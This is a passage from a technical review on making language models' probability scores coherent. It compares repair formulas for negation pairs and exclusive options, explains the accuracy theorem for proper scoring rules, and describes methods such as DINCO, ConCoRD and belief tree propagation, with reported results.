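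Several results that Li and colleagues report for Qwen's first-token readout fit this explanation, although they do not propose it themselves. The readout's scores were too low for plain claims and for both kinds of denial. It rejected both sides in about 60 percent of pairs when its score for the claim was between 0.1 and 0.9, and in 26 percent of other pairs. Its violations were also larger on items where people disagreed about the label. When the prompt asked for a probability for each answer, which leaves less room for this use of "no", the number of pairs with both sides rejected fell from 196 to 10.

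If this is what "no" means, a score near 0 may mean only that the claim lacks proof, so it isn't a sign that the model is confident the claim is false. That would explain Qwen's low scores for both "the label is entailment" and its denial.

One result counts against this reading. Evidence that establishes Y also establishes "Y or Z", and evidence can establish "Y or Z" without establishing which one is true. Because Y and Z exclude each other, the score for "either Y or Z" should therefore be at least the sum of the scores for Y and Z. Qwen's score was 0.041 below that sum on average, and the confidence interval for the difference excludes zero. The low first-token probabilities on "yes" and "no" for these questions may have distorted this figure, but if it is accurate, "not established" cannot be the complete explanation. The prompt also specified that exactly one label applied, which should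 have made the model less likely to leave the question open.

### Explanations that the data cannot separate

A preference for the word "no" would produce most of the same results in Qwen as the "not established" reading. A preference that acts on log-odds changes uncertain scores most, so it would also make the model reject both sides more often when it is unsure. Comparing these results with written probabilities can't separate the two explanations, because writing a probability removes both the choice between "yes" and "no" and any special meaning of "no". Adding a third answer, "cannot be determined", would be a better test. Most of Qwen's double rejections should move to the new answer if its "no" means "not established", but many should stay if it just has a preference for the word.

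Suggestibility and a preference for "yes" are even harder to tell apart. In the birth-year example, being asked about a claim multiplies its odds by six, which adds a constant to its log-odds. A bias towards the token "yes" has the same effect. The high totals in the experiments with generated answers and the larger excess under uncertainty are compatible with both explanations.

Changing which answer word accepts the claim can separate word preference from suggestibility, because a suggestible model would switch words to keep accepting the claim. Braun's questions come close to such a test. "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" name the same option, so a model with extra confidence in that option would answer "yes" more often to the first and less often to the second. Four of the five models gave a surplus of "yes" answers across the two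 questions, which points to a preference for the word, although "Do you disagree" may itself suggest that there is something to disagree with.

Without a paraphrase control, the difference between "not X" and "either Y or Z" could also come from the wording of those particular sentences rather than from negation or disjunction in general. For Jev, shrinkage plus a separate error on questions with "not" fits the averages best, but the only evidence for the separate error is the gap it is meant to explain. Jev's developer has not published its architecture, so researchers cannot look inside the model to check.

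## Formulas for making related scores coherent

Software that acts on a model's scores needs one probability per claim, even when the scores contradict each other. Many formulas can make incoherent scores coherent, and each is based on a guess about what distorted them. If the guess is right, the formula recovers the model's underlying credence exactly. All of the formulas can be used without knowing which claims are true.

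### A claim and its negation

Suppose a claim scores s, its negation scores n, and the model's underlying credence in the claim is p. The log-odds of a probability x are L(x) = log(x/(1 − x)), and the function σ from the discussion of truth queries turns log-odds back into a probability.

| Repair | New score for the claim | Error it removes exactly | s = 0.70, n = 0.60 | s = 0.11, n = 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
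| Average | (s + 1 − n)/2 | The same amount added to both scores | 0.550 | 0.345 |
| Ratio | s/(s + n) | Both scores multiplied by the same number | 0.538 | 0.208 |
| Log-odds | σ((L(s) − L(n))/2) | The same amount added to both log-odds | 0.555 | 0.292 |

In each case, the negation's new score is 1 minus the claim's. Substitution confirms the third column:

- If s = p + b and n = 1 − p + b, then s + 1 − n = 2p, and half of that is p.
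- If s = mp and n = m(1 − p), then s + n = m, and s/m = p.
- The log-odds of 1 − p are −L(p). If L(s) = L(p) + c and L(n) = −L(p) + c, half the difference is L(p).

The home-win pair has scores of 0.70 and 0.60. The entailment pair consists of Qwen3.8-27B's average first-token scores for "the label is entailment" and its denial, treated here as a single pair. The results of the three repairs differ by at most 0.02 on the home-win pair, but by up to 0.137 on the entailment pair.

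The average equals 0.5 + (s − n)/2, and the ratio equals 0.5 + (s − n)/(2(s + n)). The two results therefore differ more when s and n are far apart and their sum is far from 1. For the entailment pair, the sum is 0.53, so the ratio is nearly twice as far from 0.5 as the average is.

The two queries can be treated as giving two estimates of the same probability, s directly and 1 − n from the negation. For the entailment pair, these are 0.11 and 0.58. The average weights them equally, and the log-odds repair weights their log-odds equally. The ratio is a weighted average that puts 79 percent of the weight on 0.11. That weighting is correct if a common multiplier shrank both scores, but otherwise there is no obvious reason to prefer the lower estimate.

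All three repairs give the claim a score above 0.5 exactly when s is greater than n, so a program with a threshold of 0.5 will make the same decision whichever repair it uses. With a threshold of 0.25, the program would reject the entailment claim if it used the ratio, but accept it if it used either of the other two repairs.

The average and the log-odds repair each have a second justification. A result in *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) implies that the average is the best estimate if both scores are frequencies from equally large samples. Suppose 7 of 10 samples support the home-win claim and 6 of another 10 support its negation. Then 11 of the 20 samples (7 + 4) favour a home win, a frequency of 0.55. Paleka and colleagues derive the log-odds repair from their bets with logarithmic payoffs. It is the coherent price at which a bettor trading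 against the model makes the same profit whether the claim is true or false.

The log-odds repair is sensitive to small changes in scores near 0 or 1. With s = 0.99 and n = 0.60 it gives 0.89, and raising s to 0.999 lifts the result to 0.96, while the average stays at about 0.70. If s is exactly 1, the repaired score is 1 for any n below 1, and if both scores are 1 the formula is undefined. One remedy is to limit scores to a narrower range first, but the result then depends on the range chosen. When Li and colleagues measured violations in log-odds, the gap between Jev and Qwen was 1.74 with scores limited to between 0.01 and 0.99, and 1.24 with scores limited to between 0.05 and 0.95.

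Real errors rarely fit any of the three assumptions exactly. The average works only if the scores for a claim and its negation are too high or too low by the same amount, but Jev's scores were on average 0.047 too high for claims and 0.007 too high for their negations. Half the difference, 0.020, would remain after averaging, so the repaired scores for Jev's three labels would still sum to about 1.06, down from 1.14. Qwen's first-token scores were too low by 0.095 for claims and 0.169 for negations. The same repair would raise the total for its three labels from 0.71 to about 1.11, so making every negation pair coherent can turn a total that is too low into one that is too high.

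None of the three formulas can correct an error that leaves the pair coherent, such as an equal pull towards 0.5 on both scores.

### Several exclusive options

Suppose that exactly one of four options is right and that their scores are 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, a total of 2.

| Original score | Division by the sum | Nearest point in squared distance | Common log-odds shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.637 |
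| 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.226 |
| 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.115 |
| 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.021 |

Dividing each score by the sum of the scores extends the ratio to any number of options and cancels any multiplier the scores share. This is the usual method. For example, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses it whenever a model's stated probabilities for the options of a multiple-choice question do not sum to 1.

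Projection replaces a set of scores with the nearest coherent set, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. When the scores sum to more than 1, it subtracts the same amount from each, except that any score that would fall below 0 is set to 0. For example, if the scores for four options sum to 2 and the last is 0.1, subtracting 0.25 from each would bring the total to 1 but take the last score to −0.15. The last score is therefore set to 0, and subtracting 0.3 from each of the other three brings their sum from 1.9 to 1. For a claim and its negation, the same procedure gives the claim a new score equal to the average of its original score and 1 minus the negation's score.

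A common log-odds shift multiplies every option's odds, x/(1 − x), by the same number. The odds here are 9, 1.5, 0.67 and 0.11, and multiplying them by about 0.195 gives the scores in the last column. With more than two options there is generally no simple formula for the multiplier, but a computer can find it quickly by trial and error. The total of the scores rises steadily from 0 towards the number of options as the multiplier grows, so exactly one multiplier makes the total 1. The method fails when several options score exactly 1, as eight of GPT-4.1's answers about the Tunisian official did, because no finite shift can lower those scores.

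Hess and Levine show that the log-odds shift is also a projection, under a different measure of distance. They define the distance as the extra logarithmic penalty expected from reporting the original scores if the new scores were the true probabilities.

The three methods lower the scores differently. Division halves every score here, so the 0.9 option loses the most. The nearest-point method subtracts an equal amount from each option until one reaches zero. The log-odds shift lowers scores near the middle of the scale the most, and the 0.6 option loses 0.374. Unlike the repairs for a negation pair, these methods can lead to different decisions at a threshold of 0.5. Here, the top option falls below the threshold under division but stays above it under the other two.

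The distance to the nearest coherent point also measures incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar's arbitrage profit is similar but uses the largest single change instead of the squares. Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad (2026) used the distance on 12 models in *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models*. They trained classifiers on the models' internal activations, rather than asking the models questions, to estimate whether each statement was true, false or neither. The estimates for two statements and a conditional linking them needed a median adjustment of 0.015 to 0.062 to become coherent, depending on the subject.

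### When the total is below one

Scores that total less than 1 are already coherent unless one of the options has to be true. Projection does not change such scores, but division raises them. If three wrong answers score 0.02 each, dividing by their total of 0.06 raises each to 1/3, which turns a correct rejection into substantial confidence. Wang and Stengel-Eskin therefore divide only when the total is above 1.

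If the scores for an exhaustive set of outcomes total less than 1, they need to be raised. *Locally Coherent, Globally Incoherent* (2026) lists exhaustive sets, including one of three outcomes for the World Health Organization's declarations of international health emergencies in 2026. Language models gave these outcomes 0.16, 0.44 and 0.11, a total of about 0.71. Moving to the nearest coherent point adds almost 0.1 to each score and raises the leading outcome to 0.54, whereas dividing each score by the total raises it to 0.62. Both results are coherent, and the choice between them depends on whether it seems likelier that the scores are all too low by the same amount or by the same factor.

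### What the accuracy theorem guarantees

De Finetti proved that for every incoherent set of scores there is a coherent set with a smaller total squared error, whichever claims turn out to be true. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007) extended this from squared error to every continuous proper scoring rule. A scoring rule is a penalty for the gap between a probability and the outcome, and it is proper if reporting one's real probability gives the lowest expected penalty. Squared error is proper. For example, someone who gives a claim a probability of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.24 from reporting 0.6 and 0.2425 from reporting 0.65. The absolute gap is not proper, because the same person can lower the expected penalty from 0.48 to 0.47 by reporting 0.65 instead of 0.6.

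The theorem has two halves:

- If a set of scores is incoherent, some coherent set has a lower total penalty in every possible case.
- If a set of scores is coherent, no other set does at least as well in every possible case.

Predd and colleagues assume that the total penalty is the sum of a separate penalty for each claim. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) shows that incoherent scores lose in this way even under much weaker conditions.

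For squared error, the first half has a short geometric proof. Treat a set of scores as a point in space with one coordinate per claim. Every possible outcome is also a point, with a 1 for each true claim and a 0 for each false one. The coherent sets are exactly the weighted averages of these outcome points, so they form a region with no dents or holes. Let f be an incoherent set, g the nearest coherent point, and v the actual outcome. The angle at g between the lines to f and to v must be at least a right angle, because otherwise a small step from g towards v would stay inside the region and come closer to f. It follows that

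|f − v|² ≥ |f − g|² + |g − v|².

The left side is the original squared error and the last term is the squared error after projection, so projecting reduces the error by at least |f − g|². For the home-win pair, which projects to 0.55 and 0.45, the reduction is at least 2 × 0.15² = 0.045.

| Scores for claim and negation | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|
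| 0.70 and 0.60 | 0.09 + 0.36 = 0.450 | 0.49 + 0.16 = 0.650 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.2025 + 0.2025 = 0.405 | 0.3025 + 0.3025 = 0.605 |

The theorem says that some coherent set does better in every case. It does not say that every coherent set does, and the ratio can do worse. For the entailment pair, the totals are:

| Repair | Claim's score | Squared error if the claim is true | Squared error if the claim is false |
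|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.110 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| Average | 0.345 | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| Log-odds | 0.292 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Ratio | 0.208 | 1.26 | 0.09 |

If the claim is true, the ratio raises the squared error from 0.97 to 1.26, and the log-odds repair also does slightly worse than no repair. The ratio is still a reasonable choice when such claims are usually false, because it lowers the expected error as long as the claim is less than about 48 percent likely to be true.

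Each of the other two formulas has a guarantee under its own penalty. With the logarithmic penalty, the log-odds repair lowers the entailment pair's penalty by 0.292 whichever claims are true, which is exactly the violation that Paleka and colleagues' measure assigns to the pair. Dividing by the sum is the projection for an asymmetric proper scoring rule, under which a score of x has a penalty of x − log x if the claim is true and x if it is false. For a partition with total T, dividing by the sum always lowers this penalty by T − 1 − log T, which is positive unless T is 1. Few users would choose this rule deliberately, because the penalty for confidence in a false claim never exceeds 1 while the penalty for doubting a true one has no limit.

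A repair that is guaranteed to reduce the error may not reduce it the most. In the example with four options, all three repairs reduce the squared error whichever option is right. Of the three, division gives the lowest squared error if the top option is wrong and the highest if it is right. The projection gives the last option a score of 0, so under a logarithmic penalty its error would be infinite if that option were right.

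The guaranteed gain is small when the violation is small. If the scores in a negation pair sum to v more or less than 1, the projection lowers the total squared error by v²/2, or v²/4 per claim. For Jev's average violation of 0.064, the reduction is about 0.001 per claim.

The guarantee also applies only to the set of claims as a whole. If the home team wins, the projection raises the squared error of the home-win claim from 0.09 to 0.2025, but lowers the error of the negation by more. Kato (2026), in *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence*, proves that no formula can avoid this problem for a single question without knowledge of the answers, because the scores for that question may already be well calibrated, with all the error in the related questions. In that case, any change to the question's scores raises its expected squared error by the average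 square of the change.

Calibration can also get worse. In one of Kato's examples, a model always gives three labels scores of 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and the labels are correct 60, 20 and 20 percent of the time. The projection changes the scores to 0.5, 0.5 and 0. The average squared error per label falls by 0.01, but the average gap between score and frequency rises from 0.167 to 0.200, partly because the first label's score already matched its frequency before the projection changed it.

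These limits explain why repair can improve accuracy little or not at all in practice. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* warns that projection can reduce accuracy. This is consistent with the theorem, because the paper is concerned with accuracy on the original questions, and the related questions, which a model had generated, mostly had no observed outcomes. In its test on GPT-5.1's forecasts, projection removed every violation but improved the Brier score by only 2.79 percent, from 0.1517 to about 0.1474. Paleka and colleagues repaired GPT-4o-mini's forecasts with their betting method and kept only the new forecast for each original question. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules used for the repair, but accuracy did not reliably improve.

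### Effects on rankings

Dividing all of a question's scores by the same positive number preserves their order. The log-odds shift and the nearest point also preserve it, though the nearest point can create ties at zero. None of these methods can therefore correct a wrong top answer.

Division can change how different questions rank against each other, however, because each question has its own total. Suppose the options score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 on one question and 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on another. Before division, the first question has the higher top score. After division, its top score falls to 0.375, while the second question's stays at 0.7. A system that sends its least certain answers to a human reviewer would then send the first question's answer before the second's, instead of the reverse.

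Wang and Stengel-Eskin found that this reordering can be useful. They measured how often a randomly chosen right answer scored higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, which depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing each score by the total, with weights for overlapping answers, raised this rate from 0.817 to 0.853 for Qwen3-8B on trivia questions.

### Rescaled scores and multiple-choice answers

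Even after division by the sum, Jev's yes-or-no scores differed from its multiple-choice answers by an average of 0.096, and Qwen3.8-27B's first-token scores by 0.085. Li and colleagues conclude that normalization alone doesn't explain the gap, because the two kinds of question carry different information. Jev's developer gives a similar explanation, that a choice question is relative to its options while a yes-or-no question is absolute. But the prompts stated that exactly one label applied, so the correct probabilities were the same for both kinds of question. Li and colleagues advise against treating separate yes-or-no scores as a distribution or mixing the two kinds of question in one decision rule. They tested only division by the sum, and a correction that assumes a different error might bring the two sets of scores closer.

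## Normalizing over alternatives the model generates

Dividing an answer's score by the total for all its rivals requires a list of rivals. Open questions don't come with one as multiple-choice questions do, so Wang and Stengel-Eskin have the model generate the rivals. Their method is called DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, where a distractor is an alternative answer, like a wrong option in an exam. It requires no training and no knowledge of the right answers.

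### How DINCO works

The most useful alternatives are those the model would rate as true, because leaving them out makes the total too low. Finding them directly would require a truth query for every conceivable answer. DINCO instead collects answers the model is likely to generate, since a model usually rates these as plausible. It uses beam search because ordinary sampling would keep returning the most likely answer.

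Companies that host models often don't offer beam search. If they provide the probabilities of the top few tokens, the software can cut the main answer off before some token, replace that token with a likely alternative, and have the model continue from there. If they provide only text, the software prompts the model for a list of candidate answers. For longer texts such as biographies, the software separates out the single claims and prompts the model for a plausible but false variant of each.

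The model then scores the main answer and each rival in separate truth queries. A small second model compares the answers, and its estimates give each rival c two weights:

- The uniqueness weight is u(c) = 1 / Σ P(c′ implies c), where the sum runs over all the rivals c′, including c itself.
- The contradiction weight k(c) is the average of two probabilities, that the main answer contradicts c and that c contradicts the main answer.

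If the main answer a has score s(a), the weighted total is

T = s(a) + Σ u(c) × k(c) × s(c),

and the normalized score is s(a) / max(1, T), so a total below 1 changes nothing.

Finally, DINCO averages the normalized score with the share of sampled answers that agree with the main one. If the normalized score is 0.50 and five of six answers agree, the result is (0.50 + 0.83)/2, or about 0.67. The two numbers provide different information because the answer a model is most likely to write is often not the one it rates most likely to be true. Among ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions, the answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to write also had the highest P(True) on only 592 questions.

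### What the weights do

Suppose a model answers "1912" to a question about a founding date, and beam search returns three alternatives, two of which give the same year. The scores in this example are invented, and the weights assume that the second model classifies every pair correctly.

| Answer | Score | Uniqueness | Contradiction | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1912 (main answer) | 0.8 | – | – | 0.8 |
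| 1915 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| in 1915 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| the year 1912 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The weighted total is 1.2, so the normalized score is 0.67, the same as if the list had contained 1915 once and no second version of 1912. Without the weights, the total would be 2.4 and the score would fall to 0.33.

Real weights are less tidy. In the question about the cello case, the jar of pickles and the jar of pickled gherkins had uniqueness weights of 0.50 and 0.51. "A secret weapon" scored 0.97 but added only 0.05 to the total, mainly because it hardly contradicts the main answer, "A gun". Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 reduced the confidence in "A gun" from 1.00 to 0.17. The reference answer is "A machine gun", so a lenient grader might count "A gun" as correct. Even so, 0.17 is reasonable, because the model would have accepted a bomb or a stash of drugs just as readily.

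The weights probably matter most when the model knows the answer, because unweighted division would treat variants of that answer as competing answers. With Qwen3-8B on trivia questions, the calibration error was 0.240 for uncorrected P(True), 0.358 with unweighted division, and 0.171 with the weights.

### Results

Wang and Stengel-Eskin tested the method on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA and, with larger models, about 1,000 from SimpleQA. Another language model graded the answers, and its grades matched a human's on 96 of 100 and 99 of 100 sampled answers. The full method used five rivals and five sampled answers, while methods based only on rivals or only on samples used ten.

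The ranking columns show how often right answers scored higher than wrong ones.

| Method | Qwen3-8B, TriviaQA: calibration error | Ranking | GPT-4.1, SimpleQA: calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain P(True) | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| Probability of writing the answer | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |
| Ten guesses in one reply | 0.341 | 0.604 | 0.338 | 0.632 |
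| Normalization alone | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Full DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |

With Qwen3-8B, agreement among 100 samples was still less well calibrated than DINCO, even though the sampling took 7.6 times as much computation. DINCO also reduced saturation, giving different scores to 99.8 percent of pairs of questions, compared with 67.0 percent for plain P(True), so users have more choice about where to set a threshold.

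Some baselines ranked answers better. One, the probability that the model writes the answer, did better for GPT-4.1 and for Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.773 versus 0.762), though neither difference was statistically significant. That baseline suits only short answers with a standard form, because a model can word a longer answer in many ways, each with a low probability.

DINCO lost more clearly when the experimenters used only GPT-4.1's text. Its ranking score was only 0.605, against 0.750 for agreement among samples, though its calibration error was better, at 0.161 against 0.220. Someone deciding which answers to check by hand would have done better with agreement alone.

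Averaging with agreement did not always help either. For Qwen3-1.7B on TriviaQA, normalization alone had an error of 0.084, while the full method had an error of 0.177. For claims in biographies written by Gemma-3-4B, the errors were 0.123 and 0.172. Agreement alone was poorly calibrated in both cases, with errors of 0.233 and 0.197.

With Qwen3-32B on TriviaQA, normalization alone raised the calibration error from 0.153 to 0.194. Division can only lower scores, so the error must have risen because some answers ended up with too little confidence. The full method had an error of 0.065, probably because the agreement scores were too high and the two errors partly cancelled. DINCO's good calibration may therefore depend partly on a balance between these errors that differs between models.

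### Showing all the candidates in one prompt

Asking for several answers and their probabilities in a single reply takes less computation. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Just Ask for Calibration* because psychologists had found that people become less overconfident when they consider alternatives first. Asking GPT-4 for four guesses instead of one reduced its calibration error from 0.201 to 0.056 on science exam questions and from 0.350 to 0.198 on questions that invite common misconceptions. On TriviaQA, where a single guess was already well calibrated, the error rose from 0.024 to 0.041.

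Wang and Stengel-Eskin object that a joint prompt hides the incoherence their method uses, because the model can use arithmetic to make the probabilities sum to one. When the answers are queried separately, a total near 1 suggests that the model has settled on an answer, and a total near 6 shows that it would accept almost any answer. Their results support the objection. For both models in the table, asking for ten guesses in one reply gave much larger calibration errors than DINCO.

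A different joint prompt gives much better calibration, however. Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, point out that models asked for several guesses may assign them probabilities that sum to more than 1. They had models reason about all the possible answers, add "None of the above", and assign probabilities that sum to 1. On two sets of open-ended questions, GPT-4.1's calibration error was 0.277 when it gave one answer and a confidence, 0.186 when it gave two guesses, and 0.100 with the new prompt.

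Both additions to the prompt helped. The error was 0.126 without "None of the above" and 0.175 without the instruction that the probabilities sum to 1. When the experimenters dropped that instruction and divided by the sum themselves, the error was 0.125, but the ranking score was 0.674, compared with 0.718 when the instruction was included. Having the model distribute the probability therefore seems to produce a better ranking than dividing afterwards.

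Getting well-calibrated answers from a model therefore doesn't require exposing its incoherence first. The two studies used different questions, so their errors of 0.100 and 0.089 don't show which method is better. A joint prompt still can't reveal whether the model would accept a different answer when proposed alone.

Just showing a model alternative answers can increase its overconfidence. In *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers*, Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026) added other candidate answers to the truth query. On questions with one correct answer, Llama 3.1 70B's average P(True) rose from 79 to 88 percent, though only 48 percent of its answers were right.

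### A later test on small models

In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) ran DINCO on 2,000 questions with four small models. They compared it with a simpler normalization of their own and with the models' written confidence.

| Model | Error: written confidence | Error: DINCO | Error: simpler normalization | Accuracy: ordinary answers | Accuracy: DINCO's answers |
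|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.170 | 0.101 | 0.065 | 57.6% | 46.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.225 | 0.117 | 0.120 | 64.4% | 52.2% |
| Phi 3.5 Mini | 0.251 | 0.110 | 0.154 | 66.7% | 56.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.256 | 0.408 | 0.141 | 51.6% | 32.7% |

DINCO improved calibration on three models and ranked their answers better than the other two methods did. On Gemma 2 2B, however, its calibration error was 0.152 higher than that of written confidence. DINCO's main answers for Gemma came from beam search and were 19 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary ones. That drop alone could explain the higher error. Hedna and colleagues attribute the error to the weights, but the weights play no part in choosing the main answer. They suggest keeping the ordinary answer and using beam search only to find rivals.

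Their simpler normalization omits the weights and the agreement step. It raises each candidate's P(True) to the power 1/τ and divides each result by their sum, so τ = 1 is ordinary division. This formula is from their appendix. The main text uses exp(P(True)/τ) instead, which would keep nearly all of Llama 3.1 8B's scores below about a third and could not produce the reported error. Ordinary division had an error of 0.083 to 0.195 across the four models, lower than written confidence on every one. On a fifth model, Qwen 2.5 3B, no value of τ helped.

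The errors in the table use a different τ for each model, from 0.7 for Llama 3.2 3B to 3.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, chosen because it gave the lowest error of the five values tested. Choosing τ this way requires knowing the right answers, so someone who has only the questions cannot tune the method for its best results.

Most of the questions were also multiple-choice, and for those the simpler method used the options as alternatives. When Hedna and colleagues replaced a quarter of the questions with open versions, the method reduced Llama 3.2 3B's error only from 0.195 to 0.173. With the original questions, it had reduced the error from 0.170 to 0.065. The alternatives that a small model generates may be a poor substitute for a good list, although a different τ might have worked better for the open questions.

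### Where normalization over rivals fails

Normalization can correct overconfidence only if the model rates some of the rivals as plausible. If it rates one wrong answer as true and every alternative as false, the total stays near 1 and its samples will mostly agree, so DINCO leaves the confidence high. Missing rivals also limit the correction. With five rivals, the total cannot exceed 6, so an answer with a P(True) of 1.00 keeps a normalized score of at least 0.17, however many other answers the model would have rated as true.

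Questions with several correct answers cause the opposite error. Wang, Ni and colleagues built a benchmark of these questions, such as naming one person who won a given prize in a given period. As the number of correct answers rose from one to six, Llama 3.1 70B's accuracy increased from 48.0 to 61.7 percent, but agreement among its samples fell from 51.3 to 35.9 percent.

They did not test DINCO, but half of its score comes from agreement among samples. The other half is the normalized score, which depends on the contradiction weights. Suppose two correct answers each score 0.9 and the samples split evenly between them. If the second model classifies the answers as compatible, the normalized score stays at 0.9 and DINCO gives about 0.7. If it classifies them as contradictory, both halves are about 0.5, and so is DINCO's score.

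The division also assumes that the same multiplier inflates every score for a question, which can be badly wrong. In one example from Wang and Stengel-Eskin's biographies, a rival claim about an actress's film role scored 0.07 in plain text and 1.00 in a copy with stray asterisks around it. The uniqueness weights halved both scores, but the copy with asterisks still raised the total to 1.48, and dividing by that total reduced the main claim's confidence from 0.49 to 0.33. If both copies had scored 0.07, the main claim's confidence would have been about 0.48.

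The separate truth queries require extra computation. For Qwen3-8B, DINCO took 32 percent more computation than agreement among ten samples. This fell to 10 percent more when the model judged each rival in the same conversation where it had written that rival. Calibration stayed about the same, but the ranking score fell from 0.879 to 0.852.

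## Repair across larger sets of claims and through training

The formulas described so far repair one group of claims at a time, such as a negation pair or a list of rival answers. But a claim usually belongs to several groups at once, and repairing one group can break another. Suppose a model gives these invented scores to three claims about a bridge:

- A, "The bridge opened in 1932": 0.8
- B, "The bridge opened before 1940": 0.4
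- C, "The bridge opened in 1950": 0.6

Suppose a model gives claim A a score of 0.8, B 0.4 and C 0.6. A implies B, so A's score must not be higher than B's. C excludes both A and B, so C's score must not sum to more than 1 with either of theirs. The scores violate the implication and the exclusion between A and C, but B and C sum to exactly 1, which is allowed. Replacing the scores of A and B with their average, 0.6, fixes the implication but raises the sum for B and C to 1.2, which violates their exclusion.

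Repairing one pair after another eventually works here, but the result depends on the order. Starting with the implication gives scores of 0.50, 0.55 and 0.45, while starting with A and C gives 0.50, 0.50 and 0.40. Projection handles all the constraints together and gives 0.53, 0.53 and 0.47, with a smaller total squared change than either sequence.

Joint repair is difficult with many claims. Twenty claims have over a million combinations of truth values, and the logical links may rule out only some of them. As Dragonevskiy notes in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (2026), checking a set of probabilities for full coherence is NP-complete. No known method is fast on every large set, so practical methods simplify the problem.

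### Choosing the most probable consistent answers

Mitchell, Noh and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference*, look for consistent verdicts instead of coherent probabilities. Their method, ConCoRD, uses a second model to estimate whether one answer implies or contradicts another. It then searches for the combination of verdicts with the highest product of these factors:

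- An accepted claim with probability p contributes its odds, p/(1 − p), and a rejected claim contributes 1.
- A relation that the second model detects with confidence r contributes 1 if the verdicts respect it and 1 − r if they violate it.

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum of weights, and a standard program called a MaxSAT solver can maximize that sum, at least approximately. If the second model is 90 percent confident in each of the three relations between the bridge claims, the leading combinations and the model's original verdicts compare as follows.

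| Accepted claims | Odds | Violated relations | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 × 0.67 | None | 2.67 |
| C only | 1.5 | None | 1.50 |
| None | 1 | None | 1.00 |
| A and C (original verdicts) | 4 × 1.5 | Two | 0.06 |

ConCoRD would accept A and B and reject C, reversing two of the model's three verdicts to keep the one the model was most confident about.

Mitchell and colleagues tested the method on yes-or-no questions about 85 entities, mostly animals and plants, with the question-answering model Macaw. For the larger of two versions, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.855 to 0.931, and the share of relevant implications that the answers respected rose from 0.871 to 0.947. F1 reached only 0.905 when the solver strictly followed the dataset's own list of implications instead of relations that a model had estimated and the experimenters had filtered by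 confidence.

ConCoRD needs some labelled questions to set the confidence filter and the relative weight of the two models. It also outputs verdicts rather than probabilities, so a user can't tell whether the model's credence in an accepted claim should be 0.55 or 0.95.

### Treating scores as noisy evidence

ConCoRD treats a score of 0.8 as odds of four to one that a claim is true. Belief tree propagation instead uses estimates of how often true and false claims receive such a score. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Probabilistic Framework for LLM Hallucination Detection via Belief Tree Propagation*, estimated these frequencies from biographical statements with known truth values. The last column below is calculated from their figures, assuming that true and false claims are equally common.

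| Model's score | Share of true claims | Share of false claims | Probability of truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.29 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 or more | 0.65 | 0.32 | 0.67 |

The scores are saturated. Most true claims and a third of the false ones score at least 0.9, so a score of 0.8 is evidence against a claim.

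The method starts from the claim to be judged and has the model generate a tree of related claims. The model can split the claim into parts, write premises that support or contradict it, or write corrected versions. If a claim is true, everything it implies must be true and everything it contradicts must be false. If it is false, the method gives each of those claims an even chance of being true.

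With A as the starting claim and B and C as its branches, the calculation compares how well each truth value of A explains the three scores:

- If A is true, B is true and C is false, so the scores have probability 0.08 × 0.10 × 0.15 = 0.00120.
- If A is false, B and C could each be true or false, so the scores have probability 0.13 × 0.125 × 0.125 = 0.00203, where 0.125 is the average of 0.10 and 0.15.

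The probability of A is 0.00120/(0.00120 + 0.00203), or about 0.37. Belief tree propagation therefore rates A as more likely false than true, while ConCoRD accepts A from the same scores. The branches have little effect here because scores of 0.4 and 0.6 are weak evidence. If B had scored 0.95 and C 0.05, the probability of A would have risen to 0.54.

The tree also leaves out some logical relations. It treats B and C as independent once the truth value of A is fixed, so both can be true when A is false, even though they exclude each other. It also has no separate category for exact negations and classifies them as contradictions. As a result, it gives the negation of a false claim only an even chance of being true, when the negation must be true.

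Hou and colleagues tested how well the method separates true statements from false ones. With GPT-3.5 on science texts, it scored a randomly chosen true passage higher than a randomly chosen false one 79.1 percent of the time. The figure was 75.5 percent for plain truth queries and 77.4 percent for SelfCheckGPT, which compares a statement with other sampled responses. On biographies, SelfCheckGPT did better, at 82.6 percent compared with 80.7 percent for the method.

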